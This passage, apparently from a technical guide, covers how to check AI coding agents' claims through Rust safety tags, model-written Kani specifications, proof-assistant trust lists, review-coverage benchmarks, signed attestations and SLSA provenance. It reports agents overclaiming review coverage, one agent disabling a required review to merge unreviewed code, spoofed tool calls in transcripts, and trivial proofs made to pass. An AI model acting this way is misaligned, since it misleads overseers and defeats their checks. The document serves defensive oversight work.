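A reviewer can often avoid having to verify a safety comment by asking the agent to replace the unsafe block with `buf[i]`. Rust then checks the index when the program runs, so `i = 8` would stop the program instead of leaking a byte. The unsafe version is only slightly faster, so the reviewer can ask for this change unless someone has measured that the program needs the extra speed.

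### What Safety Tags check

Ordinary safety comments are free text, so no program can even tell whether one addresses the right conditions. Rao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust*, propose replacing them with *safety tags*, which are standard names for common requirements. They define 21 basic tags. One of them, `InBound`, requires that the memory an operation touches lie within a single allocated object. For an operation on $n$ values of type $T$ starting at address $p$,

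$$[\,p,\; p + \text{size}(T) \times n\,) \subseteq \text{one allocated object}$$

In the example above, the array occupies the eight bytes from address $a$ to $a + 7$. The faulty call reads one byte at $a + 8$, which is outside the array.

An unsafe function lists the requirements its callers must satisfy as tags. Each caller must either mark every tag as checked or pass the requirement on to its own callers. A linter compares the two lists and reports an error if a tag is missing. Rao and colleagues' tags can express the requirements of 96.1% of the 516 public unsafe functions they found in Rust's standard library, excluding most compiler internals.

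The linter compares only names, so it would accept the faulty `byte_at` if an agent marked `InBound` as checked. Kani or a careful reader would still have to check whether `i` is in range. The 96.1% is therefore the share of functions whose conditions can be written in a standard form, and does not measure how many calls meet those conditions.

The tags are more useful when requirements change. Rao and colleagues describe a library function that reads eight bytes from an address supplied by the caller. In version 1, the bytes can start anywhere, but version 2 uses a different read operation that requires the address to be a multiple of eight. The function's name and types stay the same, so the compiler gives no warning. If a project that calls the function has a comment saying "these eight bytes are readable", that comment fully justifies the call in version 1 but not in version 2. With tags,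 the linter would report that nobody has dealt with the new alignment condition.

Even careful experts leave conditions out. The same audit found missing or wrong conditions in the documentation of 27 standard library functions, and the Rust project accepted all the corrections. An agent that copies the conditions for its safety comment from the documentation will repeat gaps like these. The proposal to make tags an official part of Rust was still under discussion when Rao and colleagues wrote.

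### Specifications written by a model

To check a function more generally than the harness above does, Kani needs a specification made up of *preconditions*, which callers must guarantee, and *postconditions*, which the function guarantees in return. Writing these is slow, skilled work, so developers may want a model to do it. The risk is that a specification is also a claim about the code, and a bad one can make a faulty function pass.

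The faulty `byte_at` needs only one added line:

```rust
#[kani::requires(i < buf.len())]
```

Kani now assumes that `i` is in range, so it never checks 8 and reports success. The precondition restates the false comment as an assumption for the proof. The Rust compiler doesn't enforce the precondition, so any part of the program can still pass 8.

Wang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *KAPILOT*, measured how often model-written specifications fall short. Their system, KaPilot, derives the safety requirements from a function's documentation and turns them into Kani specifications. It deliberately withholds the function's source code, because models that see the code tend to describe what it does, flaws included. The team tested KaPilot on 54 unsafe functions from the standard library for which human experts had already written specifications. With GPT-5, the results were:

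| Result | Functions |
|---|---|
| Kani passes, and the specification is at least as good as the experts' | 31 |
| Kani passes, but the specification is incomplete or empty | 17 |
| Kani does not pass | 6 |

Kani passed 48 functions, but in 17 (35%) the pass proved less than it should have. Seven specifications assumed more than the experts' did, and 14 guaranteed too little or the wrong thing; some had both faults. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better, with 34 good specifications and 16 poor ones. Both models date from 2025, so these rates are probably out of date, but a pass can still mislead in the same way.

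For comparison, the researchers adapted an older system, AutoSpec, that works from the source code. With the same model, it produced 17 good specifications and 23 that passed but weren't good enough. The two systems differ in other ways, so access to the source code may not explain the whole gap. Still, a coding agent that specifies its own function has just written the source code, so it would be hard to hide the code from it.

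Specifications with contradictory preconditions are easy to detect. No input satisfies the preconditions, so any postcondition is trivially true. KaPilot tests for this by adding the postcondition `false`, which no run of the function could satisfy. If Kani still reports success, it has not examined any runs. In one case, this test exposed a precondition that allowed only types that occupy no memory, which excluded nearly every type a programmer would use.

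The test would not catch the bad precondition on `byte_at`, because many values of `i` are in range. A person has to read the preconditions and check whether callers guarantee them. Reviewers of any verified code should read the preconditions first, before the postconditions and the proof.

### What a proof takes on trust

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus verifies Rust programs, and Lean checks mathematical proofs, including proofs about software. All three can establish much stronger results than a bounded check, because a proof they accept holds for every input. But they also let the author declare a statement true without proving it, and they then use it as if it were proved.

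The false claim about the index looks like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem index_ok (i n : Nat) (h : i ≤ n) : i < n := by
  sorry

#print axioms index_ok
```

The theorem states that if `i` is at most `n`, then `i` is less than `n`, which is false when they are equal. Lean accepts it anyway because `sorry` stands in for the proof. Lean prints a warning, but other proofs can still use the theorem, and a false theorem can be used to prove anything. The last line lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Here the list includes `sorryAx`, which shows that `sorry` was used.

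| Tool | Declarations it takes on trust | How to list them |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume` statements, lemmas without a proof, anything marked `{:axiom}` | Run `dafny audit` |
| Verus | `assume(...)`, `admit()`, functions marked `external_body`, `assume_specification` | Search the source for these words |
| Lean | `sorry`, any `axiom` | Run `#print axioms` on the final theorem |

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms that a proof depends on. Most mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, and any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. The command should be run from a file that the agent didn't write, because Lean code can redefine parts of the language, including commands.

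Some of these declarations are legitimate. For example, a verified program still has to call the operating system, which has no proof, so the author has to assume how it behaves. As with suppressions, the useful list contains only the declarations added in this pull request. An agent told to make the verifier pass can do so with one `assume`, so each new declaration needs a reason that a person has read.

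An empty list means the proof is complete, but the theorem may still state the wrong thing. Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that this makes people the weak point in verifying AI-written code. Unless the process is fully automatic, developers have to approve one specification after another, and those who are used to accepting every change an agent proposes will probably accept these too.

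A specification can be longer than the code it describes. In the KaPilot experiment, GPT-5's specifications averaged 18 lines for functions that averaged 10. Verification saves a reviewer effort only if the specification is easier to judge than the program, or if it changes less often. The second condition is easier to arrange. A person can write or approve the few properties that matter most, such as "no request reads another customer's records," and keep them in files that the agent can't edit. The agent can then rewrite the code and its proof repeatedly, and nobody has to reread the specification until someone wants to change it.

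## Checking a claim that the code was reviewed

"Reviewed for injection flaws, none found" claims both that the reviewer looked at the code and that the reviewer would have noticed a flaw. A program can check most of the first claim by comparing the transcript with the files, but it can't check the second, because an agent can read a vulnerable line without recognizing the vulnerability.

### Whether a review took place

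In some of the severe cases that Transluce found in real sessions, agents claimed that an unfinished review had passed or invented a person's approval. In one case, the repository required an approving review before anyone could merge. The agent told the user "Merging now," switched the requirement off, merged the change without a review, and switched the requirement back on.

The best evidence that an agent reviewed the code is the reviewer's saved session, which should end before the claim appears and cover the latest commit. For a person's approval, the evidence is the code host's record, since an agent can type any name into a description. Reviews that never started are harder to spot, but if a team stores every review in a fixed place, a missing one shows up as an empty folder.

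### How much of the code agents read

Smyth and colleagues used OverclaimBench, the set of file reviews mentioned earlier, to measure how much agents read. Its five tasks are a security audit of a billing service, a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief drawn from a software team's backlog. A task involves 100 to 519 files. Each of twelve models attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to state how they had scoped their review.

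The test leniently counted a file as touched if any line unique to that file appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed full coverage | No gap disclosed: share that touched every file |
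|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 23% |
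| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| All | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 37% |

Counting false statements isn't enough because it misses omissions. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 8 runs, the fewest of any model, but in 54 others it didn't disclose that it had left files unopened.

The security audit involved the least text. Its 100 files came to about 17,000 tokens, or 3.5% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, so every model had room for all of them. The researchers had planted four flaws. For example, the service stored and returned full card numbers, and it logged password-reset links. In one run, Claude Fable 5 reported, "I read the full service source," but it had touched only 41 files and found none of the flaws. GPT-5.6 Terra touched 75 files and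 found two flaws. It listed the areas it had covered but didn't mention the other 25 files. GPT-5.6 Luna read every line and found all four flaws. Smyth and colleagues chose these runs as clear examples, so they don't show how common each outcome was.

Some reports are true but misleading. In the release check, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules." It had, but a model can compile a file without reading it, and Terra had opened only 136 of them. "Cross-checked," "evaluated" and "covered" can also describe files the agent never opened. To find out what the agent read, a reader should look for the word "read" with a number of files, and then check that number.

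### What an undisclosed gap does to a report's value

Someone who receives a report usually doesn't know whether the review was complete, only whether the report has a disclosed gap. In OverclaimBench, 988 runs produced a report with no disclosed gap, and 366 of those runs (37%) had touched every file. Among all runs, the share that touched every file was 32%. The absence of a disclosed gap therefore gave the reader almost no information about coverage.

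The figure depends on two rates. If $c$ is the share of reviews that touch every file, and $m$ is the share of incomplete reviews that hide the gap, then

$$\Pr[\text{complete} \mid \text{no gap disclosed}] = \frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,m}$$

With OverclaimBench's $c = 0.321$ and $m = 0.804$, this gives 37%. If a team's pull requests are small and its agents touch every file 90% of the time, the same $m$ gives 92%, even though the agents are no more honest about the files they skip.

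The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They used larger collections with nested folders and defects spread over several files. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Results from five such tasks don't show how often the behavior would occur in ordinary pull requests, many of which change only a handful of files.

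Another limit is that a model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each incomplete report admitted, omitted or denied its gap. It judged each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times and gave the same answer every time in 91.1% of them. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be wrong. A program counted the touched files, so those counts don't have this weakness.

### Reviews that use subagents

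Splitting a review among subagents is an obvious remedy for unread files. Smyth and colleagues tested it with six Claude and GPT models in 1,200 further runs, requiring subagents in half of them and prohibiting subagents in the rest.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
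| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of those that hid or denied the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but don't improve honesty. The increased coverage still makes the average report more believable for somebody who has to act on it. Misleading reports fell from about 276 to about 183 out of 600, because far fewer reviews left gaps. Among reports that disclosed no gap, the share from runs that had touched every file rose from 48% to 69%. But when a gap does remain, the report hardly ever discloses it.

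### Computing coverage from a transcript

Nobody has to rely on the report for coverage, because the tool outputs in the transcript show which text reached the model. The method in OverclaimBench starts with the lines that occur in only one file. Shared lines, such as a license notice or a closing bracket, can't show which file the agent opened. A program then looks for each remaining line in the tool outputs, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. Here is a short version in Python, which also skips lines of 15 characters or fewer because they could match by accident:

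```python
import re
from collections import Counter, defaultdict

def norm(text):
    return " ".join(re.sub(r"[^\w\s]", "", text.lower()).split())

def coverage(files, tool_results):
    owners = defaultdict(set)
    for path, text in files.items():
        for line in text.splitlines():
            owners[norm(line)].add(path)
    seen = norm("\n".join(tool_results))
    total, read = Counter(), Counter()
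    for line, paths in owners.items():
        if len(line) > 15 and len(paths) == 1:
            path = next(iter(paths))
            total[path] += 1
            read[path] += line in seen
    return {path: read[path] / total[path] for path in total}
```

`files` holds the contents of each file in scope, and `tool_results` holds the recorded outputs. The result for each file is the fraction of its distinctive lines that reached the model, so 0 means none did and 0.4 means 40% did.

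The tool results should include those of any subagents but leave out the agent's own messages and edits. Otherwise, every line the agent wrote will count as a line it reviewed. If the agent is reviewing its own change, only results from after its last edit should count. Someone other than the agent should choose the files, and should include some that the pull request didn't change, because an agent can read every changed line of a permission function and still miss an older page that never calls it.

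The transcript has to come from the harness, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Smyth and colleagues note that after OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, the evaluator METR found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The incident was unusual, but it shows that an agent's log isn't automatically independent evidence.

FaithDetector, the model-based detector described earlier, can check a wider range of claims. This program only checks which files an agent opened, but it takes less compute, and its result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

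### Why full coverage is not a full review

Each OverclaimBench task contained one to four planted defects, and agents were more likely to miss one when they left files unread.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left the gap out | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Claimed full coverage falsely | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

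Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, so an honest report did not mean a thorough review. But their readers knew that the review was partial, while readers of the 409 false claims had been told that nothing was left to check.

Even the runs that touched every file missed almost a third of the defects, partly because "touched" is defined leniently. Among those runs, 17.8% had read less than half of the distinctive lines. The researchers also recorded the exact lines needed to identify each defect. The agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time when it had received all of those lines, compared with 1.8% when any were missing. These rates imply that the agent never fully read the evidence for around four-fifths of the missed defects. Better coverage would help with those, but not with the rest, where the agent saw the evidence and still didn't report the problem.

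The proof-checking task suggests how this happens. The researchers gave each model a single file with a faulty step and asked it to sign off. Models that approved the file often restated the step in its correct, familiar form without noticing the change. They also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the models recognized a standard argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the actual text. Much security code is just as familiar, so an agent that has seen thousands of login functions may describe what they normally do and overlook a line missing from the one it is reviewing.

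### Estimating judgment with seeded faults

A team can estimate how likely a reviewer is to recognize a flaw by planting faults in the code and counting how many the reviewer reports. This test is useful because no program can determine from a transcript whether the reviewer would have recognized a flaw. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 75%, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

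The same count gives a rough estimate of what remains. If the reviewer finds $s$ of $S$ seeded faults along with $n$ real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

$$\hat{N} = n \cdot \frac{S}{s}$$

If the reviewer finds 15 of 20 seeded faults and 3 real ones, the formula estimates 4 real faults in total, leaving an estimated one undiscovered. If the reviewer finds no real faults, the formula gives zero however poor the reviewer is, so the detection rate for seeded faults is the useful number.

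The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, so the choice of planted faults matters. A hardcoded password is easy to find, so it tests very little. A better example is a defect in OverclaimBench's release check, where the service could post a batch of entries to several accounts but checked the user's permission only for the first. Because the code did contain a permission check, it looked normal, and a search for missing checks would not have found the defect.

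Smyth and colleagues also tested the defects before using them. A model shown only the relevant files had to report the defect, then stop reporting it once the researchers repaired the code. For a defect spread over several files, the model had to report nothing when any of those files was missing. These controls distinguish a reviewer that identifies the actual fault from one that reports a problem in every file. A team can reuse its seeded faults as long as it keeps them out of repositories that agents can read. It should plant them in a copy of the project that nobody can merge.

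### Asking the author what could go wrong

Some teams ask an agent to list the security risks of a task before starting it, and the list may later appear in the pull request as evidence that someone considered them. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such lists are, using 186 feature requests from real projects in which a human developer had once introduced a vulnerability. The agent picked the weakness types that seemed relevant from a list taken from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog.

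The agent picked an average of 7.2 weakness types per task, when the average task had 1.1, so about nine in ten of its picks were wrong. It named 67% of the true types on tasks where its code was correct and secure, and 56% on tasks where its code worked but was vulnerable. Picking 7.2 of the 79 types at random would find only about 9% of the true ones. On the vulnerable tasks, though, the agent often named the right weakness and then introduced it anyway.

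The exercise also lowered the share of tasks with working code from 57.0% to 50.0%, while the share with working and secure code rose only from 11.8% to 14.5%. Zhao and colleagues tested only Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from May 2025, and newer models may well choose better. In the more recent experiment by Sun and colleagues, agents that reviewed their finished code usually named the exact flaw. Asking after the code is written therefore seems more useful than asking before, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

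### Whether a second agent finds what the author missed

A second agent has no stake in the first agent's work, and the fresh-context verifier described earlier caught more seeded faults than the builder's own tests. The best evidence on vulnerabilities in real code is SecPRBench, an October 2026 benchmark from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, a different team from the one behind FaithDetector, collected 265 real changes that had each introduced a vulnerability into widely used software such as Firefox, curl and OpenSSL. They gave agents each change, its commit message and the full source code, with no hint about the flaw, and credited a finding only if it explained the root cause. They also had the agents review a repaired version of every change.

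| Reviewer | Flaws found, of 265 | Empty reports, vulnerable code | Empty reports, repaired code | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 (78.1%) | 1.9% | 7.5% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 202 (76.2%) | 5.3% | 17.4% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 (74.7%) | 0.4% | 2.6% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 (74.0%) | 2.3% | 14.7% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 (59.2%) | 3.0% | 7.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 148 (55.8%) | 15.5% | 40.4% | $0.74 |
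| GPT-6 Luna | 147 (55.5%) | 15.8% | 36.6% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 (32.5%) | 20.0% | 24.2% | $3.33 |

These are good results for the top four, because each flaw had reached the main code and stayed there until somebody reported it. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and the older model found only four that GPT-6 Sol missed, so this kind of review is improving quickly. The rates don't transfer directly to other software. All nine projects use C, C++ or Rust, and nearly half of the flaws (125 of 265) were memory-safety errors. Agents found 73.1% of the memory-safety flaws on average but only 51.5% of the logic errors, which are probably closer to the mistakes in a typical web application.

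The most common failure, accounting for 68% of misses, was to report a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. One nine-line change to curl left a pointer to memory that the program would later free. All eight agents reported a problem in that file, but four reported a memory leak and the GPT models reported a logic bug. A developer who investigated such a report might still have found the real flaw. But one who fixed only the reported problem would have left the vulnerability in place, with a review on record.

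An empty report is what "reviewed, none found" normally means, and the table allows a rough estimate of its value. Suppose one change in 20 contains a vulnerability. If GPT-5.6 Sol reports nothing, the chance falls from 5% to about 2%:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.155}{0.05 \times 0.155 + 0.95 \times 0.404} \approx 0.02$$

For Claude Opus 5.5 it falls to about 0.8%. But Opus returned an empty report on only 14.7% of the repaired changes. On the others it listed at least one finding, and a person has to decide whether each is real. SecPRBench checked the findings only against the one known flaw, so it can't show how many were real. The repaired versions may contain other flaws, so these estimates apply only to the known one.

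Specialized security tools didn't help consistently. OpenAI's Codex Security had a detection rate 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model in its ordinary harness, mostly because it returned an empty report more often. Anthropic's Defending Code harness had a detection rate 7.7 points higher on the 260 changes it finished reviewing, but it produced 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5, at about ten times the median cost.

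Adding more reviewers has limits as well. If Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 missed flaws independently, all three would miss the same flaw about 1.3% of the time, or in three or four of the 265 cases. They all missed it in 27. The other five models found only four of those 27 flaws, so no model found the remaining 23. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the agents share blind spots, the flaws are hard to find, or their judge (also Claude Opus 5.5) was too strict. Whatever the reason, clean reviews from all three models are much weaker evidence that the code is sound than they would be if the models' misses were independent.

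### Giving the reviewer the author's transcript

A reviewing agent usually sees only the code. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it finds more problems when it also has the transcript of the agent that wrote the code. They collected 339 pieces of code that agents had written for 113 tasks. A model had identified 882 problems of all kinds in this code by comparing it with reference solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the code under several conditions.

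| What the reviewer received besides the code | Known problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| Full transcript | 25.9% |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.0% |
| Full transcript, which the reviewer first turned into a list of questions with evidence | 30.4% |

The raw transcript helped least, probably because the reviewer opened only about 10% of it. The list of questions worked better, especially for problems that made the code fail its task. Reviewers found 40.4% of those, up from 22.9%. The list also raised the typical cost of a review from around $0.50 to between $1 and $2. Some of the gain may have come from knowing what the user had asked for rather than from the transcript, because reviewers who received only the code didn't get the task description. As in SecPRBench, nobody measured how many of the extra findings were wrong.

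The study also bears on whether a model should review its own code. Given only the code, GPT-5.6 Sol found 16% to 17% of the known problems in its own code and 24% to 28% of those in the other two models' code. This could be because it misses the same kinds of problems when reviewing code as when writing it. It could also be because its code had only about half as many problems, if those that remained were harder to find.

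Anything the code's author wrote can influence the reviewer. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that all eight models they tested could reach different verdicts on identical code depending on the accompanying text, so a comment asserting that code is safe may sway a model reviewer. The reviewer should therefore treat the code author's statements as claims to test.

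In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, an agent was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. The agent wrote in its transcript that the new feature would still call those functions. To check, the reviewer registered a function that always returned 999 and ran the new feature on an input of 1. The feature returned 1, so it had skipped the registered function. If that function had been one that rejects malicious input, the new feature would have let the input through.

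## Signed records and human sign-offs

The checks described so far rely on records, such as a test log, a transcript or an approval on the code host, and an agent with enough access can alter any of them. A digital signature makes later changes detectable and shows whose key signed the record. People can also sign off on a change or a product by name, accepting responsibility for it. An agent can draft the text for either kind of signature, so a reader needs to know what each one adds to the agent's own claims.

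### What a signed attestation contains

The most common format comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording how a piece of software came to exist. Its core is the *statement*, which ties a claim to particular files or commits. Here is one about a test run. The outer fields follow in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, and the inner ones are those that in-toto uses for test results:

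```json
{
  "_type": "Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "export-service",
      "digest": { "gitCommit": "4f9c2e1..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "test-result/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      { "name": "ci.yml", "digest": { "sha256": "b81d07..." } }
    ],
    "passedTests": ["test_export_csv", "test_admin_only"],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

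(In a real statement, the two type fields hold web addresses and the digests are longer.)

The `subject` is the code that the claim concerns, identified only by its digest. The name is a label, so a statement that names "export-service" but contains another commit's digest is about that other commit. The `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim for the reader's software, and the `predicate` is the claim itself. Together, these fields cover two of the four parts of an attestation, the version and the claim. The signature will supply the party. The evidence is not included, though the format has an optional field for a link to the log.

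To sign the statement, the signer's software computes a signature from the statement's exact bytes and a private key, a secret number that only the signer should be able to use. It then puts the statement and signature in a wrapper called an envelope. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the statement.

A program should make four checks before it lets a change through, as Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe for a design from the software company JFrog:

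1. The signature is valid and comes from a signer on an approved list.
2. The predicate type is the expected one.
3. The subject's digest matches the code, which the program looks up for itself.
4. The fields in the predicate satisfy the team's rules, for example that `result` is `PASSED`.

If an agent removes an entry from `failedTests` afterwards, the first check fails. If it edits the code and commits again, the new commit has a different digest, so the third check fails. A reviewer no longer has to compare commit identifiers by hand.

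### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who signed a statement and that nobody has changed it since. Kainan and Hershman point out that it doesn't show that the statement is true or that the signer included every relevant fact.

Suppose `test_admin_only` is the weakened test of the administrator's page described earlier. The statement above would be correctly signed, and it would be accurate because the test did pass, but a reader couldn't learn from it who can open the page.

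A signature protects a statement from editing but not from deletion. An agent could run an unreliable test suite four times, delete three signed failures and submit the one signed pass. A team can prevent this by having the test service store every result where the agent can't delete it. The program that checks the statements must also treat a missing one as a failure. This is easy to get wrong on GitHub, where a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" counts as satisfied.

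The most important question about a signed record is who can use the signing key. An agent can misuse the key without being able to read it. If it can run a command that signs any file it supplies, it can get a valid signature on a statement about a test run that never happened. That signature shows only that somebody with the agent's access produced the statement. Readers should therefore ask who decides what goes into a signed record, as well as who can get it signed.

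### Keeping the signing key away from the build

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines that addresses both questions. Its build track covers provenance, the record of how a package was built from its source. SLSA's *Build* page defines three levels, which differ in how hard that record is to forge.

| Build level | Requirement | What an agent would need to forge the record |
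|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned | Permission to edit a file |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs it | Influence over the steps of the build |
| 3 | The build steps can't reach the signing key, and builds can't influence one another | A serious vulnerability in the build service |

An attack in May 2026 showed how much the third level matters. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They ran their own code inside the project's release process, where it could access the signing credential. The resulting provenance was valid and correctly named the repository, workflow and build service. Several reports described it as Level 3, but the build service did not provide the isolation that Level 3 requires.

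A coding agent that can edit the workflow, the file listing the steps that the build service runs, already has the access those attackers had to break in to get. Even without malicious intent, an agent trying to rescue a failed release might publish the package from an earlier step, before the tests run. SLSA notes that both runs that published the TanStack packages ended in failure because the workflow's tests had caught a problem, but by then the packages were out. An alert for any package that comes from a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes.

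At Level 3, an agent that edits the workflow still can't reach the key or write false entries in the provenance. But it can delete the scanning step, and the provenance will accurately describe a build with no scan. Somebody has to compare the workflow named in the provenance with the one the team approved. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls that workflow. The shared workflow should therefore be in a repository that the team's agents can't write to.

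An independent party can also test provenance by rebuilding the package from the same source. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same bytes, a difference between the two packages shows that something interfered with one of the builds. A vulnerability in the source code will appear in both packages, so the comparison can't detect it. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality from its scope.

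### Recording how the source changed

Provenance can be accurate at every level and still describe a build of code that nobody approved. In June 2026, attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to push malicious code to several repositories without review. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 affected packages, all with valid provenance. The provenance was accurate because the packages had come from the source and build process it recorded.

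SLSA's source track deals with this earlier stage. At Level 2, the service that hosts the code issues a signed record of each change to a protected branch, including who made it, when, and which rules were in force. The author of the code doesn't write this record. At Level 3, the service also enforces the organization's own rules, and at Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change. Their approval has to cover the final revision, so an agent that edits the code after approval needs a new approval.

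The agent in Transluce's case turned off a required review, merged its change, and turned the review back on, so anyone who looked at the settings afterwards would have seen nothing wrong. Under SLSA's rules, a change that enters the branch while a control is off breaks the continuity of that control, and the project can claim continuity again only from a later revision.

The two-person rule has a loophole when agents work under people's accounts. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, and it accepts a change if the uploader and the reviewer are two different trusted people. Suppose an agent uploads a change through Ana's account and Ben approves it. The record lists two people, but Ben may be the only one who read the code. If the agent has its own account, it doesn't count as a trusted person, so the change needs two human reviewers. Giving agents separate accounts is an easy way to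 make the record accurate.

SLSA also lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates dependencies, from review if no single party can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent would have trouble fulfilling the purpose of that condition even if its software never changed, because its behavior depends on instructions and files that one person can often change.

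### Signed records of agent sessions

Neither track covers what happened inside the agent's session, where a reviewer would find out whether the agent ran the scan it reported. Kainan and Hershman propose to fill this gap with a signed statement whose subject is the commit and whose predicate lists the sessions that produced the commit.

In their design, software attached to the harness records the prompts, tool calls and results as the agent works. When someone commits the code, this software uploads the logs to a separate store, then signs a statement that lists the harness and model, the person who owns the work, any human reviewers, and the digest of each session log. Before the merge or release, a program outside the agent's control fetches the statement and the logs, verifies them and applies the team's rules.

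This design controls fairly well who can get a record signed, because the log store and the key are outside the tools the agent can call. It has less control over who decides what the record contains. The recording software logs only the calls that pass through it, so a session that bypasses it leaves no log. The signature also covers every field, including an optional prose summary of the work and the reviewers' names. If the agent wrote the summary, signing it doesn't make it more credible. Reviewers' names should come from the code host's approval record, since the recording software has no other evidence that those people read anything.

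A record can also stop matching its commit, because developers routinely combine or reorder commits before merging, which gives the code a new commit identifier. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend issuing the record only after the commit reaches the main branch. That makes the record stable, but a gate that needs it before the merge would have to accept an earlier version and check again afterwards.

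The main benefit is that a reviewer would receive the transcript with the pull request. Programs that compute how much of the code an agent read need that transcript, and so do detectors that compare the agent's claims with the record. The signed statement doesn't do this checking. The proposal is a design by a company that sells software for storing and distributing packages, and Kainan and Hershman don't report any results from using it.

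OpenFab, an experimental open-source project, has the agent's own workflow issue the attestation. According to the TODO Group, a network of corporate open-source offices, OpenFab turns a request into a specification with criteria that a program can check, writes the code, runs the checks and, if they pass, signs a record of the process. A set number of people must then approve the change before it can merge.

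By the same standard, the human approval is the strongest part of this design. The signed checks share the weakness of any test suite that a system writes for its own code, so the approvers would benefit from reading the specification first.

### Evidence from hardware

The reliability of a signed log still depends on the computer that produced it. If someone has modified the recording software, it can sign false logs with a genuine key. To address this, Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes adding evidence from a security chip.

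The chip, called a Trusted Platform Module or TPM, keeps a register $R$ that software can extend but not set to a chosen value. As the computer starts, it adds a fingerprint $m$ of each program before running it:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

$H$ is the function that computes the fingerprints, and $\|$ joins two values together. Changing any program, or the order in which the programs load, changes the final value. The chip can then sign that value with a key that never leaves the chip. Sokolov's protocol also signs a fingerprint of the agent's recorded outcome, which ties the outcome to the state of the machine, and a random number chosen by the verifier, which prevents someone from reusing an old signature.

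In Sokolov's four tests, the verifier accepted a good, fresh record and detected a changed model fingerprint, an old signature presented as new, and a false outcome attached to a valid signature. The tests used a software imitation of the chip and a made-up agent record, so they show that the protocol works as designed but not that it would resist an attack on real hardware. They also didn't cover agents that call a model on the provider's servers, as most coding agents do. A chip in the developer's machine can't measure a model that runs somewhere else.

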